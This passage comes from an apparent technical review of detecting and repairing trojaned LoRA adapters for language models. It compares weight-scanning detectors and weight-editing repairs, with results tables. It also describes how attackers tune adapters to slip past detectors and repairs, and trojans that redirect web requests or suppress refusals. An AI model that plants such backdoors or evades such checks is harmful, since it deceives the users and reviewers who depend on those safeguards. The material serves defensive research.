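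Sun and colleagues also tested attackers who adjust an adapter's weights to fool the classifier, assuming the attackers can train their own copy of the classifier on the same data. Random changes never worked. In one setting, mild changes aimed at the classifier got about a third of the trojaned adapters through, and their trojans still worked on 94% of triggered inputs. Stronger changes got more than 80% of the adapters through, but the trojans then worked on at most 57% of triggered inputs. Sun and colleagues conclude that attackers must give up a lot to evade the classifier. That is true of the stronger changes, but attackers gave up little with the milder ones, which left task accuracy unchanged.

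### Twenty numbers per adapter

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues use twenty numbers in place of PEFTGuard's billion. For the corrections to Q, K, V and O in one layer, they compute the four statistics above and a fifth, kurtosis, which is high when a few entries of a matrix are far larger than the rest. A logistic regression multiplies each of the twenty numbers by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. They classify an adapter as trojaned if its score reaches a threshold.

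The team built a separate detector for each of three base models (Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 2 2B). They set up each detector with 400 clean and 100 trojaned adapters, then tested it on 50 new clean and 50 new trojaned ones. Each detector classified all 100 of its test adapters correctly.

An earlier version, *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, reported 97% accuracy and fewer than 2% false alarms on 500 adapters for Llama 3.2 3B. Only 100 of the 500 were trojaned, so calling every adapter clean would have been 80% accurate. If the figures cover all 500, the detector made about 15 errors. At most seven were false alarms, so it missed about eight or more of the 100 trojaned ones.

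The 100% result also covers a narrow range of conditions. The test trojans used the same two triggers, a rare word and a fixed phrase, as the trojans used to set up the detector, and the test tasks had also been used in setup. The team did not test the detector against an attacker who knows about it. The test included only 50 clean adapters, so even though none caused a false alarm, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 6% (at 95% confidence).

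The choice of layer is another limit. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues describe applying LoRA at layer 21, which seems to mean that the test adapters changed no other layer. If so, every trojan was in the layer the detector checked, whereas public adapters usually change every layer. When the team varied the layer, clean and trojaned adapters differed by 0.79 at layer 21 but only 0.07 at layer 9, on a scale from 0 to 1. Varying the rank had much less effect.

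The team also tested each statistic alone using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen trojaned adapter looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The figures below are averages over the four attention projections.

| Statistic | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Norm | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
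| Concentration | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Entropy | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Kurtosis | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

No statistic works best on all three models. For some statistics, trojaned adapters have higher values than clean ones on one model and lower values on another, so a hub cannot reuse a detector across base models.

The weights sometimes show what text a trojan produces. The trojans in this study produced variants of the word "hacked". For the Llama adapters, the team took the strongest direction of the correction to O and listed the 20 tokens it favoured most. A variant of the word ranked about fifth on average when 5% of the training data was poisoned, but almost never made the list at 1%.

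### Lelle's norm statistic

Lelle scanned the feed-forward layers as well as the attention layers. An adapter for Qwen 2.5 1.5B changes 196 matrices, and for each one Lelle computed the norm of the correction and adjusted it for the size of the matrix. The test statistic is the standard deviation of these norms, so it is high when an adapter changes some matrices much more than others.

The four clean adapters had values between 1.024 and 1.052 (in units of 0.0001), and the 30 trojaned ones had values between 1.062 and 1.119. A statistic unrelated to trojaning would put all four clean adapters below all 30 trojaned ones about once in 46,000 tries, so chance is a poor explanation for this separation. The scan also flagged the weakly trojaned adapters that Lelle's behavioural detector missed.

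By these figures, though, the gap between the groups is only about a third of the spread among clean adapters. Lelle describes it as about ten times that spread. A hub would also need a separate threshold for each rank. With the threshold for rank 16, the scan missed all three trojaned adapters at rank 8 and wrongly flagged all three clean ones at rank 32. Choosing the right threshold is easy, because anyone can read the rank from the shape of the A matrix.

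Differences between base models are a harder problem. The table shows the AUC for the standard deviation of the norms and for their average.

| Base model | Clean and trojaned adapters | Standard deviation of norms | Average norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4 and 30 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 and 19 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3 and 3 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

On the 7B model, the random seed used in training affected the statistic more than the trojan did. One seed produced adapters with low values and another produced adapters with high values, regardless of the number of poisoned examples. No threshold can fully separate clean adapters from trojaned ones, because their values overlap. The best of the 19 statistics that Lelle tried flagged only 9 of the 19 trojaned adapters without a false alarm.

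On Llama, the average norm perfectly separated the trojaned adapters from the clean ones, but there were only three of each. A statistic unrelated to trojans has a 1 in 20 chance of ranking all three trojaned adapters above all three clean ones, so if someone tries many statistics, at least one may do this by luck. Lelle also calls the result weak evidence and recommends relying on behavioural tests for the 7B model.

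### Asking a language model to read the weights

A trained detector gives only a score. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) tests whether a language model can find a trojan and describe it. A script compares the original weights with the fine-tuned ones and writes a one-page summary of the words that the change affects most. GPT-6 Astra then reads the summary and a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do, and decides whether the fine-tuned model does anything else that matters for security.

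The base model was the very small Gemma 3 270M. The main trojan affected code that makes web requests. When the trigger appeared, the code contacted an address ending in ".invalid" instead of the ".test" address the task had asked for.

The method worked well on fully fine-tuned models. The reader flagged 40 of 47 trojaned models and described the redirect correctly every time, while flagging 7 of 320 clean ones. The reader flagged only one of the 47 when the description said the redirect was intended, whereas a score alone cannot distinguish intended redirects from unintended ones.

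The weight-based approach failed completely for LoRA adapters. Bulut also gave the same reader input based on the two models' outputs instead of their weights, and the results were much better.

| What the reader saw | Trojaned full fine-tunes flagged | Trojaned adapters flagged | Clean adapters flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the weights | 40 of 47 | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Comparison of outputs | 46 of 47 | 41 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

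The weight summary failed on adapters partly because of its design. Half of the summary shows what the last feed-forward layer adds to the model's output, but that half was empty because these adapters changed only attention. The other half lists words linked to the strongest directions of the change. It included a form of "invalid" for only seven of the 48 trojaned adapters, and the reader did not flag those either. Still, "hacked" appeared for the Llama adapters, which suggests that some attention weights can be read this way, and Bulut does not claim that adapters are unreadable in general.

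The output comparison runs the model, but it takes very little work and needs no trigger. A script runs the base model and the adapted model on six ordinary coding tasks with the correct answers already filled in. At each position in an answer, it records the tokens that the adapter makes at least twice as likely. With a trojaned adapter, "invalid" often became more likely where the correct answer continued with "test". The increase was too small to change the model's normal output, so a tester who only read the answers would have missed it.

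This takes twelve passes through a model, compared with the 3,522 generated answers in the earlier probing example, so a reviewer with one adapter to approve can easily run it. But whether it finds a trojan depends largely on the sample tasks. All six contained a web address, which is what the trojan changed. To find the gout trojan the same way, a reviewer would need sample answers in which a brand of tablet could plausibly appear. Bulut also did not test trojans designed to avoid the comparison.

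### Why the results conflict

Dong and colleagues' negative result and the near-perfect ones are compatible. All of these studies compared trojaned adapters with clean ones trained in much the same way, but Dong and colleagues looked only at a plot of the largest singular value. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues later found that this value alone is a weak sign, with an AUC of about 0.64. A difference that small would be hard to see on a plot. Their detector succeeded by combining the value with stronger signs.

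Shared training settings also make detection easier than it would be on a hub. When the rank, learning rate and length of training are the same, the trojan is one of the few differences left, so a detector can pick up a very small effect, such as the difference of about 1% between Lelle's groups. People who upload adapters to a hub use many different settings, and the downloaded adapters in Dong and colleagues' plot varied far more than their own clean and trojaned ones did. In Lelle's 7B experiment, even a change of random seed hid the trojan.

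The headline accuracies all come from adapters that the researchers trained themselves. Before relying on a detector, a hub should run it on a few thousand of the adapters it hosts. Nearly all of those are presumably clean, so the share that the detector flags is a fair estimate of its false alarm rate.

The two studies also reached different conclusions about which sign best reveals a trojan. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that concentration was a much better sign than the norm. Lelle found that the norm was better and that concentration performed close to chance, and rejected the idea that a trojan sits in one strong direction. The choice of clean adapters may explain part of the disagreement. Lelle's all did the same task, so their norms were nearly equal and a small excess in a trojaned adapter's norm stood out. The other team's clean adapters came from eight datasets, which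 probably gave them a wide range of norms. Differences between the trojans may also have contributed, since the other team's made the model write a word unrelated to its task, while Lelle's only switched between two labels that the adapter already used. Neither study tested these explanations.

### Trojans outside the scanned matrices

PEFTGuard and the twenty-number detector read only attention matrices. If an attacker merges a feed-forward trojan into a clean adapter that changes only attention, the merged file has the same attention matrices as the clean adapter. Both detectors must therefore return the same result for the merged file as for the clean one.

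This is an inference from how the detectors work, since neither paper reports testing such a merge. Training the detector on more adapters would not help, because it would need to read the feed-forward matrices as well. Lelle's scan already reads them, and Lelle found that poisoning increased their norms by 2% to 3%, compared with 0.4% to 1.4% for the attention matrices. But Lelle tested only adapters that change both the attention and feed-forward layers, so it is unknown how well the scan works when the trojan is in the feed-forward layers alone.

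A reviewer should compare the matrices a scanner reads with the target modules in the adapter's weight file. If the adapter changes matrices that the scanner skips, a clean result does not cover them.

### What a flag means on a hub

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when trojans are rare. Suppose a hub has 36,000 adapters and 36 of them, one in a thousand, are trojaned. The 36 is invented because nobody knows the real number. A scanner that flags 97% of trojaned adapters and 3% of clean ones would flag about 35 trojaned adapters and 1,079 clean ones.

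| | Trojaned | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 35 | 1,079 | 1,114 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 34,885 | 34,886 |
| Total | 36 | 35,964 | 36,000 |

Only 35 of the 1,114 flagged adapters, or about 3%, are trojaned. If the hub removed every flagged adapter, it would delete about 31 clean ones for each trojaned one.

The scan would still help decide which adapters to test further. At 3,522 answers per adapter, testing the whole hub would take about 127 million answers, compared with about 4 million for only the flagged adapters. The hub would miss one trojaned adapter if real trojans resemble the ones used to build the scanner. The hub would miss far more if many real trojans are in matrices that the scanner does not read.

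The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the flagged adapters to be trojaned. Showing that rate would take about 3,000 clean adapters with no false alarms, and the twenty-number detector had 50 clean adapters for each base model.

A flagged adapter is more likely to be trojaned if the reviewer already had reasons for suspicion. For example, if the publisher is unknown and the file's history looks odd, the reviewer might put the chance of a trojan at 10% before the scan. A flag from the same scanner would raise that to 78%.

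## Restoring refusals by projecting or pruning adapter layers

A reviewer can reject an adapter that fails a test or try to repair it. Several repair methods compare the adapter with a safe reference and edit its weights before anyone loads it. These methods take little computing and need no training data. Researchers designed them to fix adapters that openly weaken a chat model's refusals, either by accident or because the training data included harmful examples, rather than to remove trojans.

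The reference consists of an unaligned model, trained only to predict text, and the aligned chat model made from it, which the adapter loads onto. Many developers publish the two together.

### Safe LoRA

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, subtract one model's weights from the other's. For each weight matrix, this gives an alignment matrix:

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

V contains everything that changed when the developer turned a text predictor into an assistant, including the refusals. The repair then takes four steps:

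1. For every matrix the adapter changes, compute V and the projection matrix C = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.
2. Multiply the adapter's update, ΔW = BA, by C. The result, CΔW, keeps only the part of the update that pushes the output in directions V also uses.
3. Measure the cosine similarity of ΔW and CΔW, which is 1 if they point the same way and close to 0 if the projection removed nearly everything.
4. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, replace ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise leave it alone.

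Suppose a matrix has two outputs and V affects only the first. An update that changes the outputs by (1, 1) has the projection (1, 0), and the cosine similarity between the two is 0.71. This is above a threshold of τ = 0.35, so the method keeps the update. An update of (0.2, 1) has a similarity of 0.20, which is below the threshold, so the method replaces it with its projection, (0.2, 0).

If V is square and has no zero singular values, C is the identity matrix and the projection leaves the updates unchanged. The exact version did change the updates in practice, so either V left out some directions or rounding errors contributed.

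Hsu and colleagues mostly use a faster version, C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the norm of V. It takes about 0.009 seconds to compute, compared with 2.2 seconds for the exact version. It also rescales the update, so it isn't a true projection. It multiplies the update along each main direction of V by σ²/‖V‖, where σ is V's singular value in that direction. If all the singular values are below 1, every part of the update shrinks, and projecting a layer may have nearly the same effect as deleting it.

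Consistent with this reading, when the team trained an adapter on 100 harmful examples and nothing else, Llama 2 7B answered 96% of harmful requests. After they projected every adapter layer, it answered 3%, the same as the chat model with no adapter. Its general chat score also nearly matched that model's (6.34 and 6.31 out of 10).

A more realistic test used adapters for summarising dialogues, trained on 1,000 ordinary examples and the same 100 harmful ones. Each cell in the table below gives the summary score, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, followed by the share of harmful requests the model answered.

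| Model | Chat model alone | With the adapter | After Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34.0 / 3% | 50.7 / 45% | 49.8 / 9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 28.7 / 6% | 49.4 / 21% | 49.0 / 10% |
| Gemma | 32.4 / 2% | 50.0 / 93% | 46.5 / 32% |

(Papers on these repairs call the second figure the attack success rate, although no trigger is involved. An answer counts if it contains no refusal phrase.)

On the Llama models, the repair restored most refusals and lowered the task score by less than one point. On Gemma, it lowered the score more, and the model still answered a third of the harmful requests. Safe LoRA also worked on a Llama 2 adapter trained on about 50,000 harmless examples, which had accidentally removed most of the model's refusals. It reduced the share of harmful requests answered from 87% to 7%.

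### Choosing the threshold

Safe LoRA treats each changed matrix as a layer, so an adapter that changes Q and V in 32 transformer layers counts as having 64 layers. With a threshold of 0.35, it projected seven of the Llama 2 summariser's layers, or 11%. Llama 3 needed about 35% of its layers projected. The submission draft of *Safe LoRA* reports that on Llama 2, raising the threshold only slightly, from 0.35 to 0.40, doubled the share of projected layers to 22%, and raising it to 0.50 increased the share to 48%. Projecting more layers generally made the summaries worse.

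The team also projected more layers when more of the training data was harmful, 18 layers at 30% and 34 at 50%. Someone vetting a stranger's adapter doesn't know that percentage, so they have to tune the threshold by testing the repaired adapter.

The user needs the weights of both the base model and the chat model, in the exact version the adapter was made for. If the developer published only the chat model, a copy of it that has lost its refusals can replace the base model. Hsu and colleagues made such a copy by fine-tuning the chat model on a few harmful examples, and got nearly the same results.

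### SPLoRA

Deletion is a blunter option. Ao, Dong and colleagues, in *Safe Pruning LoRA* (2025), use the same pair of models and the exact projection, but remove the worst layers from the adapter completely. They measure how far each update is from its projection with a score called E-DIEM:

score = (range of distances / interquartile range) × (d − average d)

Here d is the ordinary distance ‖ΔW − CΔW‖ for one layer, and the interquartile range is the spread of the middle half of the distances.

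Ao and colleagues present E-DIEM as a better measure for very large matrices, but its extra terms don't affect which layers SPLoRA deletes. As they define it, the average and both ranges are the same for every layer of an adapter, so the ten layers with the highest scores are also the ten with the largest distance d. Switching from similarity to distance does affect the selection, because a large update can be far from its projection even if the two point in similar directions. SPLoRA therefore tends to pick large updates, while Safe LoRA ignores size.

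The paper compares deletion with projection, applying both to layers chosen by E-DIEM. The adapters were again summarisers trained with 100 harmful examples, and the cells have the same format as before.

| Model | Untreated adapter | Layers projected | Layers deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 31.0 / 25% | 31.1 / 7% | 30.9 / 7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 30.9 / 23% | 30.5 / 6% | 31.1 / 6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.4 / 24% | 36.9 / 9% | 37.8 / 9% |
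| Gemma 7B | 32.6 / 70% | 33.3 / 30% | 34.3 / 26% |

Projection and deletion perform almost equally well on the Llama models, and deletion does slightly better on Gemma, so choosing the right layers seems to matter more than whether they are projected or deleted. Deletion also made the Llama 2 model about 12% faster.

Deleting more than ten layers did not help. Llama 2 answered 7.9% of harmful requests with five layers deleted, 6.9% with ten and 8.6% with twenty. The summary score was also best at ten. Ao and colleagues chose ten from this experiment and then used it everywhere, so the best number for another adapter may differ.

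### CSULoRA

Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, avoid the choice between keeping and removing a layer. They also start from V, but use it on both sides of the update. The main output directions of V give one projection, P, and its main input directions give another, Q. Together these split the update into four blocks:

- PΔWQ, which fits V on both sides;
- PΔW(I − Q), which fits only on the output side;
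- (I − P)ΔWQ, which fits only on the input side;
- (I − P)ΔW(I − Q), which fits on neither.

(I is the identity matrix, and Q here has nothing to do with the query matrix.) CSULoRA keeps the block that fits on both sides and multiplies each of the others by 1/(1 + λ), where

λ = E / (E_fit + 0.05 × E_total)

E is the block's energy (its squared norm), and E_fit is the energy of the block that fits on both sides. Suppose the four blocks have energies of 20, 10, 10 and 60. The denominator is 20 + 5 = 25, so the two middle blocks have λ = 0.4 and keep 71% of their strength. The last block has λ = 2.4 and keeps 29%. Since λ can't exceed 20, every block keeps at least 1/21 (about 5%) of its strength.

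The edited update can have up to twice the original rank. A final step keeps only its r strongest directions and writes them as a new B and A, so the file keeps its original shape. (Safe LoRA also preserves the rank, because it only replaces B with CB.) The edit requires no training or threshold, but it needs both models' weights.

Marchenko Breneur and colleagues trained rank-16 adapters on 19,000 examples of following detailed instructions and 1,000 unsafe examples, then compared the three repairs. Each cell gives the instruction-following score, then the share of AdvBench's harmful requests that the model answered.

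| | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model alone | 73.6 / 2.7% | 76.5 / 2.5% |
| Untreated adapter | 83.0 / 60.6% | 84.4 / 48.9% |
| Safe LoRA | 80.9 / 62.1% | 85.1 / 4.0% |
| SPLoRA | 81.2 / 52.3% | 86.8 / 50.2% |
| CSULoRA | 79.2 / 1.7% | 85.8 / 1.4% |

CSULoRA restored the refusals on both models, but on Llama it also removed 3.8 of the 9.4 points the adapter had added, or 40% of the gain the user downloaded it for. Safe LoRA failed on Llama and nearly matched CSULoRA on Gemma, the reverse of the pattern in its own paper. This test used a threshold of 0.5 because 0.35 projected so few layers that it made almost no difference. SPLoRA failed on both models with its usual setting of ten layers.

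### How well the repairs travel

Each method does best in its own makers' experiments. In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026), who were promoting a competing method, tested all three on adapters for eight fields, including medicine, law and chemistry, and found much smaller effects. SPLoRA reduced the average share of harmful requests answered from 54% to 47%, and CSULoRA reduced it to 44%. Safe LoRA reduced it from 71% to 54% in a different setup, which used a safety-trained version of the same adapter as the reference. Safe LoRA's makers didn't intend it to work that way, so its result is the least informative.

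Their explanation is that each field needs its own correction. They trained pairs of adapters, one with safety data and one without, and compared the difference within each pair across fields. These differences had an average cosine similarity of only 0.03, so the correction that makes a medical adapter safe is nearly unrelated to the one for a legal adapter. Part of this may be ordinary variation between training runs, since even an adapter and its own safe version had a similarity of 0.21. The result also doesn't rule out a shared subspace with many directions, which is closer to what V provides.

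Their own repair, NeWTral, is a neural network trained on such pairs to rewrite unsafe adapters. On adapters the team had trained, it reduced the share of harmful requests that the model answered from about 70% to 13%. On 14 adapters downloaded from Hugging Face, harmful and coherent answers fell only from 49% to 35%. Laboratory figures for the other repairs could also overstate how well they work on downloaded adapters.

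### Why restored refusals do not mean a removed trojan

The Safe LoRA, SPLoRA and CSULoRA papers do not test prompts that contain a trigger. They measure refusals of ordinary harmful requests, which would not reveal whether a trojan had survived, because a model with a well-hidden trojan refuses such requests both before and after the repair.

BEEAR, a different repair, trains a model to refuse harmful requests even when its internal activity is disturbed. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* tested it against a trojan that makes models answer harmful requests. BEEAR cut the attack success rate from 52% to 0% on a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, but hardly changed it on a Llama model with 1 billion. The survey finds more generally that defences designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely work against attacks from another. A reviewer who doesn't know the trigger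 cannot check whether a repair has removed the trojan from a particular model.

A trojan might survive Safe LoRA for several reasons. The repair replaces B but not A, which responds to features of the input. A repaired layer can therefore still detect the trigger as well as before, although the layer's effect on the output changes. Layers above the threshold don't change at all. The experiments covered only attention matrices, whereas many trojans depend on the feed-forward layers. A user could compute V for those layers too, but the published results don't show how well that works.

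V is also an unreliable test of whether an update is malicious. It reflects everything the chat model learned, including how to give helpful recommendations. The gout adapter's hidden behaviour is a helpful-sounding recommendation, so that part of the update might fit V very well. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) instead projects out directions found by comparing the adapter's output with and without possible triggers.

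*LoRA-Patch* partly restores refusals in trojaned models, but many attacks still succeed. It finds a direction associated with refusing by comparing a model's average internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts. While the adapted model runs, the patch pushes the activity in its last eight layers towards the base model's version of that direction. Across five trojans that switch off refusals, the average attack success rate on triggered prompts fell from 77% to 39% on Llama 3 8B, from 74% to 40% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 78% to 50% on Mistral 7B. Maths accuracy fell by one to two points. Three older defences, including fine-tuning on clean data and pruning, changed the average attack success rates by less than four points.

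Those five trojans were the easiest kind to repair this way, because they do harm by suppressing refusals. There is no refusal to restore when a trojan inserts a brand name or a phishing link, and strengthening refusals may not help when a trojan makes the model refuse harmless requests. In the survey's tests of BEEAR against these over-refusal trojans, the attack success rate barely changed on two Llama models but fell by 39 points on a Qwen model.

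All these repairs are even weaker against a publisher who prepares for them. Arazzi and colleagues altered an adapter to counteract NeWTral, and it answered 85% of harmful questions after the repair, compared with 2.5% without the alteration. Hsu and colleagues warn that attackers may get around Safe LoRA because its method is public.

A repair could make a trojan harder to find. An over-poisoned adapter misbehaves without its trigger, so a tester may notice the problem. If a repair suppresses that misbehaviour but leaves the response to the trigger, the adapter will pass tests it would have failed before. A reviewer should therefore run behavioural tests and weight scans on the original file before repairing it, and keep the results. A repair may be worthwhile if the adapter's only problem is weak refusals and its source is otherwise trustworthy, but the reviewer should then retest both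 the task and the refusals. Restored refusals are not a reason to accept an adapter that shows signs of a trojan.

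## Removing a trojan by projecting it out of the weights

Repairs that restore refusals can leave a trojan in place because they don't target the trigger's effect. In a more direct repair, the defender measures how the adapter's output changes when a trigger appears, then edits the weights so that the adapter can no longer change its output in that way. The edit takes seconds, requires no training and often stops the trojan completely in tests. But it removes some of the adapter's skill, and a little further training can bring the trojan back.

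### Removing one direction

Suppose the trigger moves the output of one matrix along a direction u, a vector of length 1. The repair replaces the adapter's B with

B′ = (I − uuᵀ)B

As before, I is the identity matrix, and uuᵀ picks out the part of a vector that lies along u. The repair subtracts that part. Everything the adapter adds at this matrix passes through B, so the repaired adapter cannot add anything along u, whatever the input.

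Suppose a layer has two outputs and u = (0.6, 0.8). If the trigger makes the adapter add (3, 4), which is five times u, the repair removes all of it. Suppose the adapter also adds a useful (5, 0) on ordinary questions. The part along u has length 5 × 0.6 = 3, which makes it (1.8, 2.4), and subtracting it leaves (3.2, −2.4). The first output has lost more than a third of its value, and the second is now −2.4 instead of 0. Only outputs at right angles to u, such as (4, −3), are unchanged, so the repair damages a skill more when its outputs overlap more with the trojan's.

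### Estimating the direction

In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao estimate a separate u for every matrix that the adapter changes:

1. They run 12 ordinary instructions through the model and record what the adapter adds at each matrix, averaged over the tokens.
2. They attach each of six suffixes to each instruction, which gives 72 new prompts, and record the same thing again.
3. They subtract the first recording from the second for each of the 72 pairs. The results form the rows of the trigger-difference matrix.
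4. They subtract the average row, calculate the matrix's singular vectors and take the strongest direction as u.
5. They replace B with B′ and leave A and the base model alone.

Step 4 subtracts the average shift, so u is the direction in which the shifts vary most. If every suffix moved the output by exactly (3, 4), the subtraction would leave only zeros. Real shifts differ in size from prompt to prompt, so the direction still shows up.

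The search is small because the adapter has low rank. If z is the input to the matrix without the suffix and z′ is the input with it, the suffix changes the adapter's output by BA(z′ − z). This change is always a weighted sum of B's columns, so it lies in B's column space, the set of all such sums. In Qwen2.5 0.5B, the smallest model that Fu and Gao tested, many matrices have 896 outputs, but B has only eight columns in a rank-8 adapter. The trigger's effect on the adapter's output must therefore lie in a subspace of at most eight dimensions, out of 896.

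A random direction lies almost entirely outside those eight dimensions, and removing random directions left the attack success rate at 73%. Removing the same direction from all matrices of the same size left the rate at 24%, because the trigger pushes different matrices in different directions. Removing all eight directions from every matrix sets B to zero and gives back the base model. Projection can therefore always stop the trojan if the defender removes enough, but it is difficult to do so while keeping the adapter useful.

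### Why a polite suffix can reveal the direction

A defender usually doesn't know the trigger. Fu and Gao therefore repeated the procedure with six polite endings, such as "thank you" and "please". They tried this on an adapter with three triggers, which together worked 94% of the time before the repair, and none worked afterward.

B's singular values explain this. Suppose they are 3 and 2, which is close to the typical ratio in the main test adapter. If a suffix changes the input by 1 along each of B's two main directions, the output moves by 3 in B's strongest output direction and by 2 in the other. This shift has a cosine similarity of 0.83 with the strongest direction. Singular vectors depend on the squares of the shifts, so across many such shifts the contrast grows to 9 against 4. Almost any set of suffixes will therefore give a direction close to B's strongest one. In the main test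 adapter, the direction from the polite suffixes had a median cosine similarity of 0.92 with it, and the direction from a set that included the real trigger had 0.88.

The direction found with the polite suffixes is thus the one in which the adapter responds most strongly to any change in its input. The repair works if the trojan depends on that direction, as it did in most of these tests. It may not in other tests, since Lelle found that trojaned classifiers were hardly more concentrated in one direction than clean ones.

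### How well it works

The main test adapter was trained on 1,000 ordinary technical instructions and 50 poisoned ones. Its trigger was a short phrase written like a code comment, and its trojan made the model recommend a command that downloads and runs a script. On Qwen2.5 0.5B, the exact trigger worked every time. Fu and Gao also tried 20 suffixes, including the trigger, close variants and some unrelated words, and the average attack success rate was 60.4%. Removing one direction from each matrix lowered that average to 0%.

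That test used the same 12 instructions they had used to find the directions, so they repeated it with 50 new ones. The rate fell from 70.3% to 0% (none of 1,000 prompts). The whole repair took 4.8 seconds on a laptop graphics card, including 3.8 seconds to run the prompts.

It also reduced the rate to zero on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights and on InternLM2.5 with 1.8 billion. Before the repair, fewer of the 20 suffixes triggered the trojans in those models, so the average rate was only 5% to 34%.

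The repair failed on Spark-X2.6-4B, where the average fell only from 17.5% to 16.2% and the exact trigger still worked every time. Setting B to zero did stop the trojan, so the trojan was in the adapter. Fu and Gao then shrank the whole adapter evenly. The trigger still worked 92% of the time at 70% of full strength and 25% of the time at half strength, and it stopped working at 30%. They conclude that this adapter spreads the trojan across all eight directions, so removing one makes little difference. The shrinking test is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it, because a trojan in a single direction would also weaken as the adapter shrinks.

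How well the repair works also depends on the type of trigger. With polite suffixes and one direction removed per matrix, the repair stopped trojans triggered by ordinary business phrases or by two clauses together. Trojans triggered by a clause at the start or in the middle of the request still worked 8% of the time, and those triggered by requests phrased as a double negative worked 54% of the time. Removing six of the eight directions reduced all of these rates to zero.

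A harder case was an adapter with two triggers, one for a shell command and one for a phishing paragraph in Chinese. Projecting out just one direction per matrix removed both trojans. Fu and Gao suggest that this direction switches the model from a normal reply to a memorised one, whatever the memorised text is.

A partial repair can make a trojan more effective. Editing only the first third of the layers raised the main trojan's attack success rate from 60% to 69%, although editing only the last third was enough to stop it. Editing only the attention matrices left the rate at 46%, while editing only the feed-forward matrices reduced it to zero. But the feed-forward edits were much larger, and when Fu and Gao scaled them down to the size of the attention edits, the rate was 30%.

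### What happens to the adapter's skill

Even a clean adapter has a strongest direction. Fu and Gao applied the repair to a clean adapter that had learned to answer with short commands. Its replies averaged 56 characters, compared with 141 for the base model. After the repair, they averaged 119 characters, so the adapter had lost about three quarters of the brevity it was trained for. For this reason, Fu and Gao advise against repairing every upload and recommend behavioural tests first.

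For the main trojaned adapter, they report no detectable loss on 300 multiple-choice questions, with a score of 38.3% after the repair and 38.7% for the base model. But a user who downloads an adapter wants it to be better than the base model. Before the repair the score was 41.3%, so what little advantage the adapter had was gone. (A change of nine questions out of 300 could be chance.)

Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a reference answer, is more informative. It was 24.6 with no adapter and 23.3 with the repaired one, so the repaired adapter barely helped. A clean adapter trained on 1,000 examples reached 6.1. The repair did less damage to another adapter, which had learned to begin each answer with a fixed heading. It still did so 86% of the time after the repair, down from 100%.

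### Other ways to remove the trojan

The simplest alternative, SVD truncation, deletes the largest singular component of B without running any prompts. Fine-Pruning deletes the parts of a model that ordinary inputs hardly use, on the theory that a trojan occupies them. *LoRA-Patch*, covered in the previous section, steers the model as it runs, without changing its weights. *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) presents NEEDLE, which projects a known trigger's direction out of the full model while protecting its refusals. *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (Li and Kim, 2026) describes BD-VAX, which plants new trojans in copies of the adapter to learn where trojans tend to end up.

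| Method | What it needs besides the adapter | Attack success, before and after | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-direction projection | Base model, 12 instructions, 6 suffixes | 60% → 0% | Most of the skill on one adapter, much less on another |
| SVD truncation | Nothing | 60% → 0% | Worse predictions than with no adapter |
| Fine-Pruning | Ordinary prompts | 60% → 49% with one component deleted, 0% with four | Worse predictions than with no adapter (four deleted) |
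| LoRA-Patch | Base model, harmful and harmless prompts | 74–78% → 39–50% | 1 to 2 points of maths accuracy |
| NEEDLE | The trigger, the full model's weights | 99% → 2–5% | Under 1% of general ability |
| BD-VAX | Clean examples, 12 extra training runs | 28–88% → 1–13% | Little on general tests |

The first three rows come from Fu and Gao's experiments, and the others come from each method's own paper. The trojans differ, so the percentages can't be used to rank the methods.

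**SVD truncation and Fine-Pruning.** Truncation stopped the trojan for much the same reason that polite suffixes did: the trojan depended on B's strongest direction. But truncation did more damage, leaving perplexity at 31.2. Fine-Pruning deletes whole rank components (a row of A with its column of B). Deleting one had little effect, probably because the trojan's direction was a mixture of several components. Deleting four of the eight worked, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell that four is the right number.

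**LoRA-Patch.** Building the patch takes about 15 seconds. The defender has to load it with the adapter every time, and anyone who loads the adapter without it gets the trojan at full strength. Steering the early or middle layers reduced maths accuracy to zero, so the defender has to choose the layers carefully. The method was also less effective with adapters for common-sense questions. For these, the average attack success rate fell from 74% to 42% on Llama 3 8B, but only from 79% to 71% on Mistral 7B.

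An attacker who knows about the defence can weaken it. *LoRA-Patch* tests adapters trained to keep the model's refusal direction close to the original. The patch had cut attack success by 56% on average, but it cut success by only 22% against these adapters.

**NEEDLE.** Kim and colleagues found that a trigger's direction often overlaps with the directions a model uses for refusing. In one Gemma model, plain removal of the trigger direction stopped the trojan but increased harmful answers by 14 percentage points. NEEDLE limited the increase to 6 points. It first estimates four refusal directions and puts them in a matrix R. If b is the trigger direction, it takes u = (I − RRᵀ)b, the part of b that lies outside the refusal directions, and replaces the model's weight matrix W with

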